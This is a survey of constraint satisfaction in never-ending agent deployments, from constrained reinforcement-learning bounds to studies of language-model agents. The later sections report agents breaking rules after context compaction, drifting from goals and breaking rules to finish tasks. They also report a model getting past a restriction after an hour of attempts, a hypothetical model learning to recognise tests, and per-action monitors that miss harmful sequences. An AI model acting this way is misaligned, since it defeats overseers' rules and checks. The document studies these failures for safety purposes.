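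Suppose the company leaves the server agent on before the agent knows what its actions do. As before, c(t) is 1 if power use is over the cap at step t and 0 if not, and Rule C limits the average cost to 0.025. Let r(t) be the reward at step t, and let J* be the highest average reward of any policy that keeps the limit. After T steps, two sums measure how the agent has done:

Regret(T) = [J* − r(1)] + … + [J* − r(T)]

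Violation(T) = [c(1) − 0.025] + … + [c(T) − 0.025]

Regret is the reward the agent has lost compared with an ideal policy that had nothing to learn. Violation is the number of steps the agent has spent over the cap minus the number that Rule C allows. Rule C allows 250 such steps in the first 10,000, so an agent that has spent 400 over the cap has a violation of 400 − 250 = 150.

If an agent exceeds the limit and never improves, its total violation grows in proportion to T. Researchers look for algorithms whose regret and violation grow more slowly, for example in proportion to √T. The violation per step then shrinks like 1/√T, so in the long run the average cost comes within the limit. These bounds omit constants and logarithmic factors, and most hold only with high probability.

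### Three assumptions about recovery

No algorithm can guarantee low regret in every model. If one wrong action leads to a place that the agent can't leave, the agent may take that action before it knows better. The theorems therefore assume that the agent can recover, and three versions of this assumption are common. Each implies the next:

ergodic → unichain → weakly communicating

In the table, a "fixed policy" is one whose choices depend only on the current state.

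| Assumption | What it requires | Does the server agent's disk meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ergodic | Under every fixed policy, the agent keeps returning to every state. | No. An agent that never deletes logs never sees an empty disk again. |
| Unichain | Every fixed policy ends up in a single region, wherever the agent starts. | No. If an agent cleans up in good time but does nothing once the disk is full, its starting state decides where it stays. |
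| Weakly communicating | Some policy leads from any state to any other, apart from states that every policy eventually leaves for good. | Yes, if the agent can always empty a full disk. |

Chen, Jain and Luo (2022), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes with Constraints*, call ergodic models "self-explorative" because the agent sees every state whatever it does. They add that, even without constraints, learning is possible only if the model is at least weakly communicating. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, give an example that does not meet this condition, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper that cannot stand up again after a fall.

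### Putting a price on violations

Chen and colleagues gave the first algorithms with guarantees for weakly communicating CMDPs. In ergodic models, they achieved √T regret with a violation that stays below a constant. In weakly communicating ones, their efficient algorithm has T^(2/3) bounds on both regret and violation. A variant achieves √T, but it has to solve a planning problem that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. In 2023, Ghosh and colleagues extended this work to models that describe states and actions by a list of features, where their efficient algorithm has a bound of T^(3/4).

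Yu, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, improved that bound to T^(2/3). Their method puts a price λ on violations, so that the agent maximises

average reward − λ × (average cost − limit)

with no separate constraint. *Strong duality* means that for some price, the highest score in this problem equals the highest reward possible under the original limit. Researchers already knew that this holds for unichain models. Yu, Baek and Lee proved it for weakly communicating ones.

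The proof describes each policy by the share of time it spends on each combination of state and action. In a unichain model, the possible shares form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and strong duality follows from linear programming theory. In a weakly communicating model, the solid has gaps. Suppose the agent can run the company's website on server 1 or server 2, starts on server 1 and needs one step to switch. A fixed policy can spend almost half its time on each server by switching very rarely, but no fixed policy can spend exactly half on each and no time switching.

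Yu and colleagues show that such gaps occur only on the surface of the solid and never at its corners. Policies can therefore get arbitrarily close to any point in the solid, so the gaps do not change the best value under the limit. They also do not change the best score for any given penalty weight, because one of the corners always achieves it.

During learning, the algorithm keeps adjusting the price, and each adjustment changes the reward that the agent is trying to predict. This extra variation stops the known proofs for such methods from reaching √T.

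### A running total in the state

The later method by Yu and colleagues (September 2026) avoids a changing penalty weight by adding the running total of violations to the state. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) treat violations as shortening the agent's horizon. They note that their approach cannot represent an exact running budget without such an addition to the state.

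The **running total** described earlier, here called z, starts at 0 and equals the violation so far, apart from rounding.

**A bounded penalty.** A function Φ gives the total penalty for a violation of z:

- Φ(z) = 0 if z is at most 0
- Φ(z) = Λz² / (2W) if z is between 0 and W
- Φ(z) = Λ(z − W/2) if z is above W

Here W is √T, and Λ is 2 divided by the *slack*, which is how far below the limit some policy can keep the average cost. If the agent can stay under the power cap forever, the slack is 0.025 and Λ is 80.

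**The adjusted reward.** At each step, the agent receives

r(t) + Φ(z(t)) − Φ(z(t + 1)).

Suppose T is 1,000,000, so W is 1,000. When z is 100, a step over the cap lowers the agent's reward by about 7.8, and a step under it adds back 0.2. Once z exceeds 1,000, these figures stay at 78 and 2. If the penalty kept growing like z², the rewards could become so large that the proof would fail. Sauté RL's infinite penalty for exceeding the budget would cause the same problem.

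**The telescoping sum.** When we add up the adjusted rewards, each Φ(z(t + 1)) cancels against the same term at the next step. Since Φ(0) = 0, only the last one remains:

total adjusted reward = total reward − Φ(z(T + 1))

The agent therefore pays only for the violation still outstanding at the end, and the rule for the reward never changes.

**Learning in blocks.** The agent knows how z changes, so it only has to learn how the servers behave. It divides the T steps into √T blocks of √T steps each. Before each block, it plans from its current estimates, with a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. The servers and z don't reset between blocks, but each plan ignores everything after its own block.

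For problems without constraints, *Learning Infinite-horizon Average-reward MDPs with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) limits the cost of this shortcut to

T × span / H,

where H is the length of a block and the span is the largest difference in long-run worth between two states. In other words, the agent loses at most one span per block. The server agent may see no reason to start a clean-up near the end of a block, but if it can always clean up later, the loss is limited.

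**Separating the two sums.** Standard arguments show that the regret measured in adjusted rewards grows like √T. It follows that

Regret(T) + Φ(z(T + 1)) ≤ a multiple of √T, up to logarithmic factors.

The penalty is never negative, so the regret alone meets this bound. Bounding the violation takes one more step, because an agent that breaks the limit can earn more than J*. Its regret would then be negative and could offset a large penalty. Strong duality limits this gain to at most 1/slack per unit of violation, apart from terms of order √T. Above W, the penalty rises by 2/slack per unit. The penalty grows faster than the gain, so z is at most a multiple of √T, again up to logarithmic factors.

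The table compares the efficient algorithms for weakly communicating models, with all constants left out.

| Algorithm | Growth of regret and violation | Value at T = 1,000,000 | Per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and colleagues | T^(3/4) | 31,623 | 0.032 |
| Chen and colleagues | T^(2/3) | 10,000 | 0.010 |
| Yu and colleagues, with a price | T^(2/3) | 10,000 | 0.010 |
| Yu and colleagues, with a running total | √T | 1,000 | 0.001 |

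Apart from logarithmic factors, no algorithm can improve on √T for both sums at once. The new method covers only models with finitely many states that fit in a table. Whether the same is possible for models described by features is an open question. In a small simulation of 32,000 steps, both of the new method's sums grew more slowly than T. Violations grew in proportion to T for the efficient algorithm by Ghosh and colleagues and for the one by Chen and colleagues, which earned more than J* by breaking the limit. Both algorithms' guarantees may take hold only in longer runs.

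### What a √T bound permits

The total violation may still grow without bound. Ignoring constants, in its first million steps the server agent could spend 1,000 more steps over the cap than Rule C allows, and in its first four million, 2,000 more. This may be acceptable if the cap is meant to limit wear on a power supply, but not if every excess step could start a fire.

The constants are also large. The bound on violation includes a factor equal to the number of states squared times the number of actions, which is 50,000 for 100 states and 5 actions. Even if every other factor were 1, the bound would fall below T, the largest possible violation, only after 2.5 billion steps, or about 4,750 years at one step a minute. The simulation suggests that the algorithm does much better than its bound, but then the evidence for a real deployment comes from the simulation rather than the theorem.

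Good steps also offset bad ones, as they do under any limit on an average. Some papers report "zero violation", but Yu and colleagues point out that in one such result this means only that the expected signed sum is at most zero, so individual steps may still be unsafe.

The method also requires T in advance, because T determines the length of the blocks and the shape of the penalty. An agent with no planned end has no T. The company could restart the algorithm for longer and longer stretches, but the theorem covers only one stretch.

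Most importantly, the assumptions exclude irreversible harm. The bonus for rarely tried actions makes the agent try actions because it does not know their effects. In a weakly communicating model, the worst result is a detour. If one of those actions can permanently destroy the disk, the guarantee no longer applies. With a known control-invariant set, the agent would know which actions to avoid, but computing one requires some of the knowledge the agent is supposed to be learning.

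### When training treats a time limit as an ending

Most developers train an agent in episodes even if it will later run without them. The learning algorithm can then learn the wrong thing if it treats a cutoff at the time limit as a true ending. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) analyses the effects of this error.

Their simplest example has two states. In state A, the agent can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can't leave B, where it gets a reward of −1 at every step. If the episode ends after T steps, the best plan is to wait in A and jump at the last step. If the run continues past step T, the agent is stuck in B and keeps losing 1 at every step.

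Pardo and colleagues saw something similar when they gave the Hopper robot the remaining time as an input. It learned to throw itself forward just before the end of the episode, because the episode was over before the fall carried any penalty. The server agent could likewise learn to leave the last alerts open. A continuing deployment also has no correct value for "steps remaining".

Without a clock, the agent cannot learn such tricks, but its training data become contradictory because the same state is sometimes followed by more rewards and sometimes by nothing. The agent therefore learns an inaccurate average. In a small grid where episodes lasted three steps, an agent trained this way always headed for the nearest goal, worth 20 or 50 points, even when it had too little time to reach it.

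The remedy for a continuing task is to count the estimated value of what would follow the time limit. With this correction, the agent in the grid learned to go for the 50 points, and Hopper, trained in episodes of only 200 steps, learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) found significant improvements from the same correction, especially for two simulated robots that often reached the time limit, and noted that researchers often leave this detail undocumented. Estimates of future *cost* also need the correction, because otherwise a disk that is about to overflow at step 1,000 looks safe.

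### Robots that learn without resets

The correction makes episodic training suitable for a longer run, but the training still depends on resets. In *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained two simulated animals, a cheetah and a fish, with a standard algorithm and varied the time between resets from 1,000 to 200,000 steps. Performance fell sharply for both animals as resets became rarer.

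For the cheetah, they largely fixed the problem by treating every 1,000th step as the end of an episode. This introduces the bias that Pardo and colleagues warn about, but here it helped by breaking up long chains of estimates that depended on other estimates. It did not help the fish, which has to reach a target and then get away from it before it can practise again, whereas the cheetah can practise running indefinitely.

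Sharma and colleagues also released a benchmark of six robot tasks, with resets only every 100,000 to 400,000 steps. It scores each algorithm in two ways:

- *Deployed evaluation* tests the learned policy in separate episodes from the usual starting states.
- *Continuing evaluation* takes the average reward over the whole training run, mistakes included.

The table shows results for placing a mug, closing a door and inserting a peg. A deployed score of 1 is perfect.

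| Method | Mug, deployed | Mug, continuing | Door, deployed | Door, continuing | Peg, deployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithm | 0.32 | 0.012 | 0.00 | 0.373 | 0.00 |
| With a second policy that undoes the task | 0.94 | 0.005 | 1.00 | 0.329 | 0.00 |
| With a second policy that seeks new states | 0.96 | 0.001 | 0.54 | 0.369 | 0.00 |
| With a curriculum of practice goals | 0.98 | 0.009 | 0.94 | 0.574 | 0.02 |
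| Standard algorithm with frequent resets | 0.80 | – | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |

The two scores can rank methods in opposite orders. On the mug task, the standard algorithm had the worst deployed score but the best continuing score, because it could stay at the goal and collect rewards while the other methods spent time practising. The continuing score is the relevant one for an agent that learns on the job, as the server agent would here. Neither score counts violations of a limit.

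One advantage of learning without frequent resets was that the policies depended less on where the task started, because their training had covered more of the table. When Sharma and colleagues started the mug task from states spread evenly over the table, the policy trained with frequent resets lost 37.4% of its performance. The policy trained with the curriculum lost 2%, and the one trained with the undoing policy lost 14.3%.

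More recent experiments confirm that resets matter. Wan and colleagues ran four standard algorithms for 3 million steps on five simulated robots, all chosen or modified so that they could recover from any position. On three of the five, no algorithm learned a reasonable policy in most runs. Adding random resets, on average every 100, 1,000 or 10,000 steps, often helped a great deal. For a swimming robot, the best of these reset frequencies increased one algorithm's advantage over random behaviour by 1,384%. For a robot that pushes objects, resets made little difference.

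They identified two causes. A humanoid robot that was supposed to stand up spent long periods stuck in poor positions near the ground. It could have escaped but did not explore enough to find out how. In the swimmer, one joint angle drifted from 0 to −50 radians, about eight full turns, so the network kept receiving numbers it had never seen. Converting the angles to a range of one turn left the physics unchanged and raised the performance of three algorithms by 347% to 1,608%. For the server agent, an input such as "alerts received since the start" could cause the same problem, because it stays small in every episode but grows without limit in a deployment.

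### Limits in a changing environment

The surroundings can also change during a long deployment. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, tested whether agents still keep a limit when that happens. In one benchmark, a simulated cheetah has to run below a speed limit while it loses and regains its front or back leg every million steps. In another, a robot arm switches between three household tasks and must not tip over a coffee mug.

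They compared PPO, which ignores costs, with CPO, which limits them, and with two versions of *elastic weight consolidation* (EWC). EWC reduces forgetting by discouraging changes to the parts of a network that mattered for earlier tasks. Their own version, Safe EWC, also subtracts five times the cost from the reward. "Forgetting" is the share of its earlier performance gain that the agent has lost when it returns to a task.

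| Algorithm | Cheetah, total cost | Cheetah, forgetting | Arm, total cost | Arm, success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7,368 | 0.242 | 112,210 | 89% |
| PPO with EWC | 6,423 | 0.242 | 130,253 | 88% |
| CPO | 496 | 0.588 | 68,818 | 85% |
| Safe EWC | 393 | 0.180 | 25,014 | 14% |

Safe EWC did well with the cheetah, but with the arm it kept costs down largely by failing to do the job. The arm's costs also varied enormously between runs, so those differences are uncertain. The most relevant result for a fixed rule is that CPO's costs jumped when the arm changed tasks, although the rule about the mug had stayed the same. They jumped again when a task came up for the second time. The agent had apparently tied its safe behaviour to the old task and had to learn it again.

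The conditions were favourable because the agents could learn when a task had changed, the limits applied only on average, and the arm's tasks still came in episodes of 500 steps. Coursey and colleagues leave to future work limits that an agent must never break.

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) adjusts the constraints as the environment changes. In a simulation of cars merging onto a motorway, the method predicts traffic conditions and requires larger gaps when the predicted danger is higher. When traffic changed strongly, the average number of violations was 165.10 without constraints, 4.76 with fixed constraints and 1.55 with adaptive ones. The average reward fell from 177.56 without constraints to 119.48 with fixed constraints and 109.70 with adaptive ones.

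The method read the current traffic conditions directly from the simulator, which a real car could not do. Tomashevskiy's guarantee holds only if the predictions are accurate and a safe action exists at every step. One part of the method is hard to carry over to an endless run. It divides the remaining safety budget by the expected number of remaining steps to decide how much of the budget the next step may use. As that number goes to infinity, the permitted amount goes to zero.

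### The case for new foundations

All these studies adapt ideas from episodic learning. In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) argue that researchers should replace those ideas. They identify four that support one another, so anyone who gives up one soon has to return to it because they still rely on the other three.

| Usual foundation | Proposed replacement |
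|---|---|
| A Markov decision process, usually with the assumption that the agent can get back to earlier states | A process in which the next observation may depend on the entire history |
| The aim is a finished product, such as an optimal policy | The aim is good behaviour in response to experience, with no separate test phase |
| The score is the expected sum of rewards | The score is *hindsight rationality* |
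| Episodic test environments | Environments with no resets and no obvious Markov state |

They argue that if a fixed policy could be optimal, an agent could stop learning once it found that policy, so the problem would not be continual. They also point out that nobody can return the real world to an earlier state. An expected sum of rewards is an average over many runs from the same start, so an agent with only one run can't estimate it.

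Hindsight rationality instead depends on whether the agent would have done better with a systematic change to its behaviour, such as starting every clean-up earlier. The regret at each step is how much the change would raise the expected discounted reward over the next H steps, given the history the agent actually had at that point. The agent is hindsight rational with respect to a set of changes if its regret, averaged over all steps so far, goes to zero for every change in the set.

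Bowling and Elelimy respond to three objections to the measure. The first is that the agent never observes what the change would have led to. They reply that it can estimate this from its own data if it acts randomly enough. The second is that the change would also have led to different histories, which the measure ignores. They accept this but say the measure still has a clear meaning, which is how much the agent would have preferred the change in the situations it actually faced. They also concede the third objection, that the measure cannot rank two agents because each is judged on its own history. Comparisons between algorithms may therefore still need the old score.

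Their first argument is also weaker for some jobs than for others. When an agent is deciding when to delete logs, all that matters may be how full the disk is, and a disk often returns to half full even though the world as a whole never returns to an earlier state.

Using the agent's own history creates a more serious problem for safety limits, because hindsight rationality gives permanent damage no weight over a long run. Suppose the server agent permanently destroys the disk at step 10, and every policy earns the same from then on. No change would have helped at any later step, so the regret at each of those steps is zero. The first ten steps count for less and less in the average, and the agent becomes hindsight rational. The theorems on regret and violation avoid this case by assuming that no damage is permanent, an assumption that hindsight rationality doesn't need.

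## What has been seen when language-model agents run for a long time?

Some language-model agents break rules in long runs that they follow in short ones, while others show no decline. When researchers have looked for a cause, they have often found one other than length itself, such as a rule that disappeared from the agent's memory. Unlike the learners in the last section, these agents usually run with fixed *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. Their *context*, the text that the model receives at each step, changes during a run. It includes the agent's instructions, its earlier actions and their results.

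### A model built for long runs

In July 2026, OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, an account of an internal model it had designed to work alone for very long periods. Two months earlier, the company had announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. The account reports that the model then behaved in unwanted ways during limited internal use, that existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured these failures, and that the company paused access.

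One failure came from the model's persistence. Its users had told it to post its results only to an internal channel, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on called for a public post. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and got past a restriction after about an hour of trying, where earlier models had given up. A half-hour test would have missed this. A small risk per step adds up over a long run in a similar way, but here the attempts are probably not independent, since an agent that learns from its failures may become more likely to succeed with each try.

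In another case, each step could look acceptable on its own, but the sequence led to an outcome that nobody would have approved. OpenAI explains that many safety controls check one action at a time, which is no longer enough when a run lasts for hours or days. The same sequence could occur within a short episode, so the problem is not caused by the run having no end. A rule against a particular sequence of actions is still a safety property, but a monitor needs a memory of earlier steps to enforce it.

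*From Admission to Invariants* (2026) reports a similar problem in three scenarios of 1,000 steps each. The enforcement checks never found a violation, yet the measured distance from the originally approved behaviour kept growing. It passed a threshold of 0.20 at steps 336, 794 and 802, so a 300-step test would have missed all three crossings. Each scenario represents a particular kind of drift, so the results show that such checks can miss drift, but not how often this happens in practice.

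Before restoring access, OpenAI made four changes:

- It turned the failures it had seen into new evaluations.
- It trained the model to remember instructions better, after finding that its models were worse at this on long runs. The retrained model stayed aligned for longer.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole run so far and can pause the session and alert the user.
- It made long sessions easier for users to inspect and control.

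The company then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all the missed ones to be low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious cases of the model getting around the safeguards in the following weeks. But the account gives no failure rates, and replaying known failures can't measure the risk of new ones.

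### Rules that disappear from the context

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When an agent's history grows too long, the surrounding software usually replaces the older parts with a short summary, which is called *context compaction*. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether rules survive compaction.

Each of Chen's episodes begins with a rule, such as a ban on sending email outside the company. The agent then gets a long series of harmless tasks, followed by a request it can fulfil only by breaking the rule. A program checks the agent's final tool call for the forbidden effect without executing the call. Seven models attempted each of nine scenarios three times under each condition, for a total of 189 episodes per condition.

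No model broke the rule while it was still in the context. After a single compaction, the violation rate was 30%, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for both DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. With no rule at all, the rate was 47%.

The difference depended on whether the summary still contained the rule. A separate language model judged this for 405 compacted episodes with five of the models. The agents never broke the rule in the 90 episodes where it had survived, but they broke it in 38% of the 315 where it had not. Chen also used GLM-5.1 to test whether length alone could explain the violations. The model never broke the rule with an uncompressed history of 5,900 *tokens* (words or pieces of words). It broke the rule 60% of the time with a summary that omitted it, and stopped when the rule was put back into the same summary. However, 5,900 tokens is a short history for a modern agent, and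 a much longer one might still cause violations by itself.

Rule-breaking depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of episodes when it used its own summaries and in 53% when it used DeepSeek's.

Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules specific to an organisation, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as keeping a customer's social security number private. Models often follow the general norms without being given a rule, because of their training. The server agent would not learn from training that it may exceed its power cap on 25 steps in every 1,000, so Rule C is the kind of rule most at risk from compaction.

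Compaction had no effect on rules in the *system message*, standing instructions that the software kept intact. But violations rose by 50 points when the rule came from a user's instruction, 45 when it came from a memory entry and 33 when it came from a tool's output.

Restating the rule word for word after each compaction took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to 0%. It did not make the agents overcautious, as they completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was in the full context.

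The most worrying result for a continuing deployment is that the violation rate rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds of compaction. An agent that runs indefinitely will keep going through such rounds, and if a rule has a 95% chance of surviving each one, it has only a 36% chance of surviving 20. The cause is lost memory, not a change in what the rule means. Restating the rule keeps the losses from accumulating, because each loss lasts only until the next restatement.

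### Rules that agents can still see

Agents also break rules that are still in their context. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) distinguishes between a model forgetting a constraint during a long dialogue and remembering it but no longer applying it.

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports the steepest decline in compliance. In 4,416 trials with 12 models, an agent debugged a simulated website under eight rules about its replies, which it read at turn 2. Three rules required something, such as including an incident number, and five prohibited something, such as using bullet points. Compliance was tested at a turn between 5 and 25. Mistral Large 3 avoided bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 but only 20% at turn 25, although it included the incident number every time.

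Gamage concludes that models gradually stop obeying prohibitions but keep meeting requirements. The detailed results for four models support a narrower claim. Mistral's compliance fell sharply for two of the five prohibitions and stayed at 87% or higher for the other three. At every turn tested, Qwen 3.5 failed more than half the time to end its reply with a fixed tag, which was one of the requirements. Gemma 4 31B followed all eight rules throughout, except for two slips when its context included a long list of extra tools.

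For the other eight models, Gamage recorded only how often at least one rule failed. Without the extra tools, this rate rose from 3% at turn 5 to 47% at turn 25 for Llama 3.3 70B, but fell from 10% to 3% for GPT-4.1. Each figure comes from about 30 trials. Across the models, failures depended on how much text was in the context, and the number of turns made no clear further difference.

One possible explanation is that models copy their own earlier replies. Following a requirement leaves an example to copy, but following a prohibition leaves no visible trace. Breaking a prohibition does leave an example, so one bulleted list may lead to more. Gamage could not separate this effect from weaker attention to old text. If copying is the cause, violations are not independent, and extrapolating a rate from short tests would underestimate how many violations follow the first. It is also unknown whether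 compliance with rules about real harm would decline as it did with these formatting rules.

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, found a smaller decline in 1,650 sessions with the coding agent Claude Code. The agent's configuration file contained an instruction to begin every function with a certain comment. The odds of compliance fell by about 5.6% with each additional function. At that rate, an agent that complied 95% of the time on its first function would comply about 89% of the time on its sixteenth. But much of the decline came within the first three or four functions, and only two of the three tasks long enough to show a decline did so. McMillan also noticed the pattern during the analysis rather than setting out to test for it. Extending the curve to thousands of functions would therefore be unjustified.

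Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied much longer runs in *ContextEcho* and found that most models lost some of their usual assistant style early, after which the loss stayed roughly constant. They collected 57 real sessions, mostly programming work, one of which had 9,643 agent steps. At 12 points in that session, they made a copy, asked it unrelated questions and discarded it. They gave 23 models the same session history and scored how far each one still answered in its usual style, on a scale from 0 to 3. In 17 models, the score was at least 0.3 points lower than after meaningless text of the same length. The drop could appear by the first point measured, and compaction neither reliably removed it nor made it worse. A single short reminder restored the usual style in nearly all the models tested.

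This is only indirect evidence about constraints, because a model that starts to admit it likes Python has not broken a safety rule. The method may be more useful than the result, since questioning a copy lets testers examine an agent in the states it actually reaches without resetting or disturbing the original.

### Histories that no test began from

*Goal drift* is an agent's tendency to depart from its original goal over time. To measure it, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated share portfolio. The agent's instructions were either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions, while emails and news articles pushed it towards the other goal. They scored drift from 0 (full adherence) to 1 (the strongest possible drift).

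The scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 over 30 steps with a plainly worded profit goal. More emphatic instructions reduced drift in every model, and with them the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens. In another version, the agents first had to pursue the opposite goal and then switch back, and they drifted more the longer the first phase lasted.

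*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 30-step test and found essentially no drift in any model except the older GPT-4o-mini. The newer models then took over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued the drift, although their instructions still stated the right goal. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the stated goal.

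This is a clear case of a formal gap. An agent's history is part of its state, so a test that starts with an empty history covers only one starting state, just as the server agent's tests covered only an empty disk. An agent that passes such a test might still be unable to recover once its history contains a long series of mistakes. The experiment doesn't show how often newer models would get into that position through their own mistakes, since none did within 30 steps.

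Early mistakes can remain in a run for a long time. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to trace the errors in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The first error typically came 18% of the way through a run, and the failure became visible a median of 67% of the run later. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in most of those no agent acted on it. Restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough to recover in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have repeated.

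Wang and colleagues also describe a run in which an agent had to ask a colleague a question. It gave its own account the colleague's name, sent the question to someone else and then waited for 81 turns until the run ended. Under Rule B, this would be an open alert, and a tester could score it as a failure only because the run ended. A continuing deployment would also have had no reset to restore the account's name.

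### Pressure to finish the task

Developers often instruct agents to keep going until a task is complete. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, measured the effect of this instruction when an agent can complete its task only by breaking a rule. They wrote 97 workplace scenarios and ran 12 open models on them. In the persistent condition, the agent received an instruction not to leave the task unfinished, and the software prompted it to continue up to six times if it stopped early.

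Persistence raised the violation rate from 32.2% to 43.6% for rules in the company's internal documents, and from 4.7% to 8.5% for the same rules stated by the user. Lost memory does not explain the increase, because in 98.3% of the persistent runs that broke a document rule, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before it first used a work tool. Longer runs can explain at most half of the increase, because the other half came from agents that broke the rule before the software first sent them back.

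*Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study by the same group, includes a task close to the server agent's job. The agent has to bring a store of records below its size limit, but the law requires the company to keep so many records that deleting all the others is not enough. Across three tasks of this kind and four models, persistence doubled the violation rate from 29.2% to 58.3%. With three open models, the rate for persistent agents was 68.8% when they worked alone and 41.7% when a simulated user asked them to justify their actions. Simulated users who only agreed or expressed trust reduced violations less.

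The cause is a conflict between instructions, which can occur in a run of any length, though a long deployment gives an agent more chances to meet one. The remedy does depend on whether the run ends. In both studies, the agent can comply by stopping and reporting that it couldn't finish, which ends the episode. The server agent's run would continue, and its disk would still be nearly full at the next step. If the company treats both the size limit and the duty to keep records as strict rules, no policy can satisfy them once the permitted deletions run out, so the agent has to ask for help before then.

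### Fifteen days without a reset

Of these studies, *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a continuing deployment. It placed groups of ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days, under rules against theft, violence and arson. Four groups each used a single model, and a fifth mixed all four models. The agents had lasting memories and could die if they ran out of energy. The results come from one representative run per group.

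| Group | Crimes over time | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | none | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | almost steady growth | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | very few | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | rapid growth until all the agents died, within four days | 0 |
| Mixed | rapid growth, then levelling off | 3 |

The Gemini group committed crimes at a steady rate, which might satisfy a limit on the average rate but would eventually exceed any limit on the lifetime total. The levelling off in the mixed group is harder to interpret. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have begun to restrain one another, but seven of the ten were dead by the end, which also left fewer agents to commit crimes.

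Even the Claude group's record of no crimes in 15 days is limited evidence about a longer run. If crimes occur at a constant rate, we can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about one every five days.

### Which failures come from the missing end?

Some of these failures match the differences between finite and endless runs, while others would occur in any run with the same context or instructions.

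| Failure | Longest run tested | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing another agent's drift (Menon and colleagues) | 52 steps | formal gap: tests begin from a clean state |
| Crimes at a steady rate (Akkil and colleagues) | 15 days | formal gap: the total has no upper limit |
| Breaking a rule after compaction (Chen) | 4 compactions | lost memory, which gets worse with repetition |
| Breaking a visible rule more often over time (Gamage) | 25 turns | growing context, possibly copied mistakes |
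| Breaking a rule to finish a task (Lee and colleagues) | 6 returns to work | conflicting instructions |

All the runs in these studies were finite, and most were short. A flat result over 25 turns or 30 steps cannot rule out a later decline, and a decline over that range may level off. Longer episodes would reduce this uncertainty but not remove it. They would help more with finding failures caused by a bad history than those caused by conflicting instructions. A short test can reveal a conflict if it contains one, but testers can find a bad history only by running the agent until one develops or by supplying one themselves.

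### When the agent keeps learning

So far, the weights have stayed fixed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers what would happen if they changed during deployment. An evaluator's report applies to the deployed model because that model is identical to the one tested. If the deployed model keeps updating its weights as people use it, it will eventually differ from the model the evaluator tested.

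For example, a coding assistant might learn that users who object to a refusal usually have a good reason, and so refuse less and less often without anyone attacking it. It might also learn to recognise tests and behave more cautiously in them. Training stores safe behaviour in the same weights as everything else, so new learning can overwrite it. The model could also learn from the tests themselves, so continuous testing is not a simple solution. One proposal is to limit how far a model may drift from its tested version and to require a new evaluation if it drifts further.

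This differs from an agent that keeps notes or looks up documents, because people can delete a harmful note but have no reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from the weights. In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote that such learning had not yet arrived at scale in the most advanced models. The argument has no measurements behind it, but the robot arm in the last section supports part of it, since its violations jumped when its task changed.

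However, fixed weights are not enough to keep an evaluation valid until the next update. The agents in the compaction and goal-drift experiments had fixed weights, and their behaviour still changed with their context. An evaluation of such a model covers only contexts similar to those tested.

A proof based on a forward-invariant set no longer applies once learning changes the agent's policy, but a shield based on a control-invariant set still works whatever the agent has learned, as long as the model of the disk is still correct.

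## Does dividing deployment into episodes restore the guarantee?

Dividing deployment into episodes restores the guarantee if every episode starts afresh, but restarting an agent usually doesn't reset its surroundings. Suppose the company ends the server agent's session every midnight and starts a new one. Each session then has a last step, a new budget and a limited number of steps in which something can go wrong. Whether test results still apply depends on the state in which the new session starts.

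### When every episode starts afresh

Let C be the total cost of an episode and T its length in steps. Suppose that episodes are independent of each other, that C and T have the same joint distribution in each one, and that both have finite averages. The *renewal-reward theorem* then states that, with probability 1,

long-run cost per step = E[C] / E[T].

The proof is short:

1. After n episodes, the cost per step so far is (C(1) + … + C(n)) / (T(1) + … + T(n)).
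2. Dividing the top and the bottom by n turns them into the average cost and the average length of the episodes so far.
3. By the law of large numbers, these averages approach E[C] and E[T].
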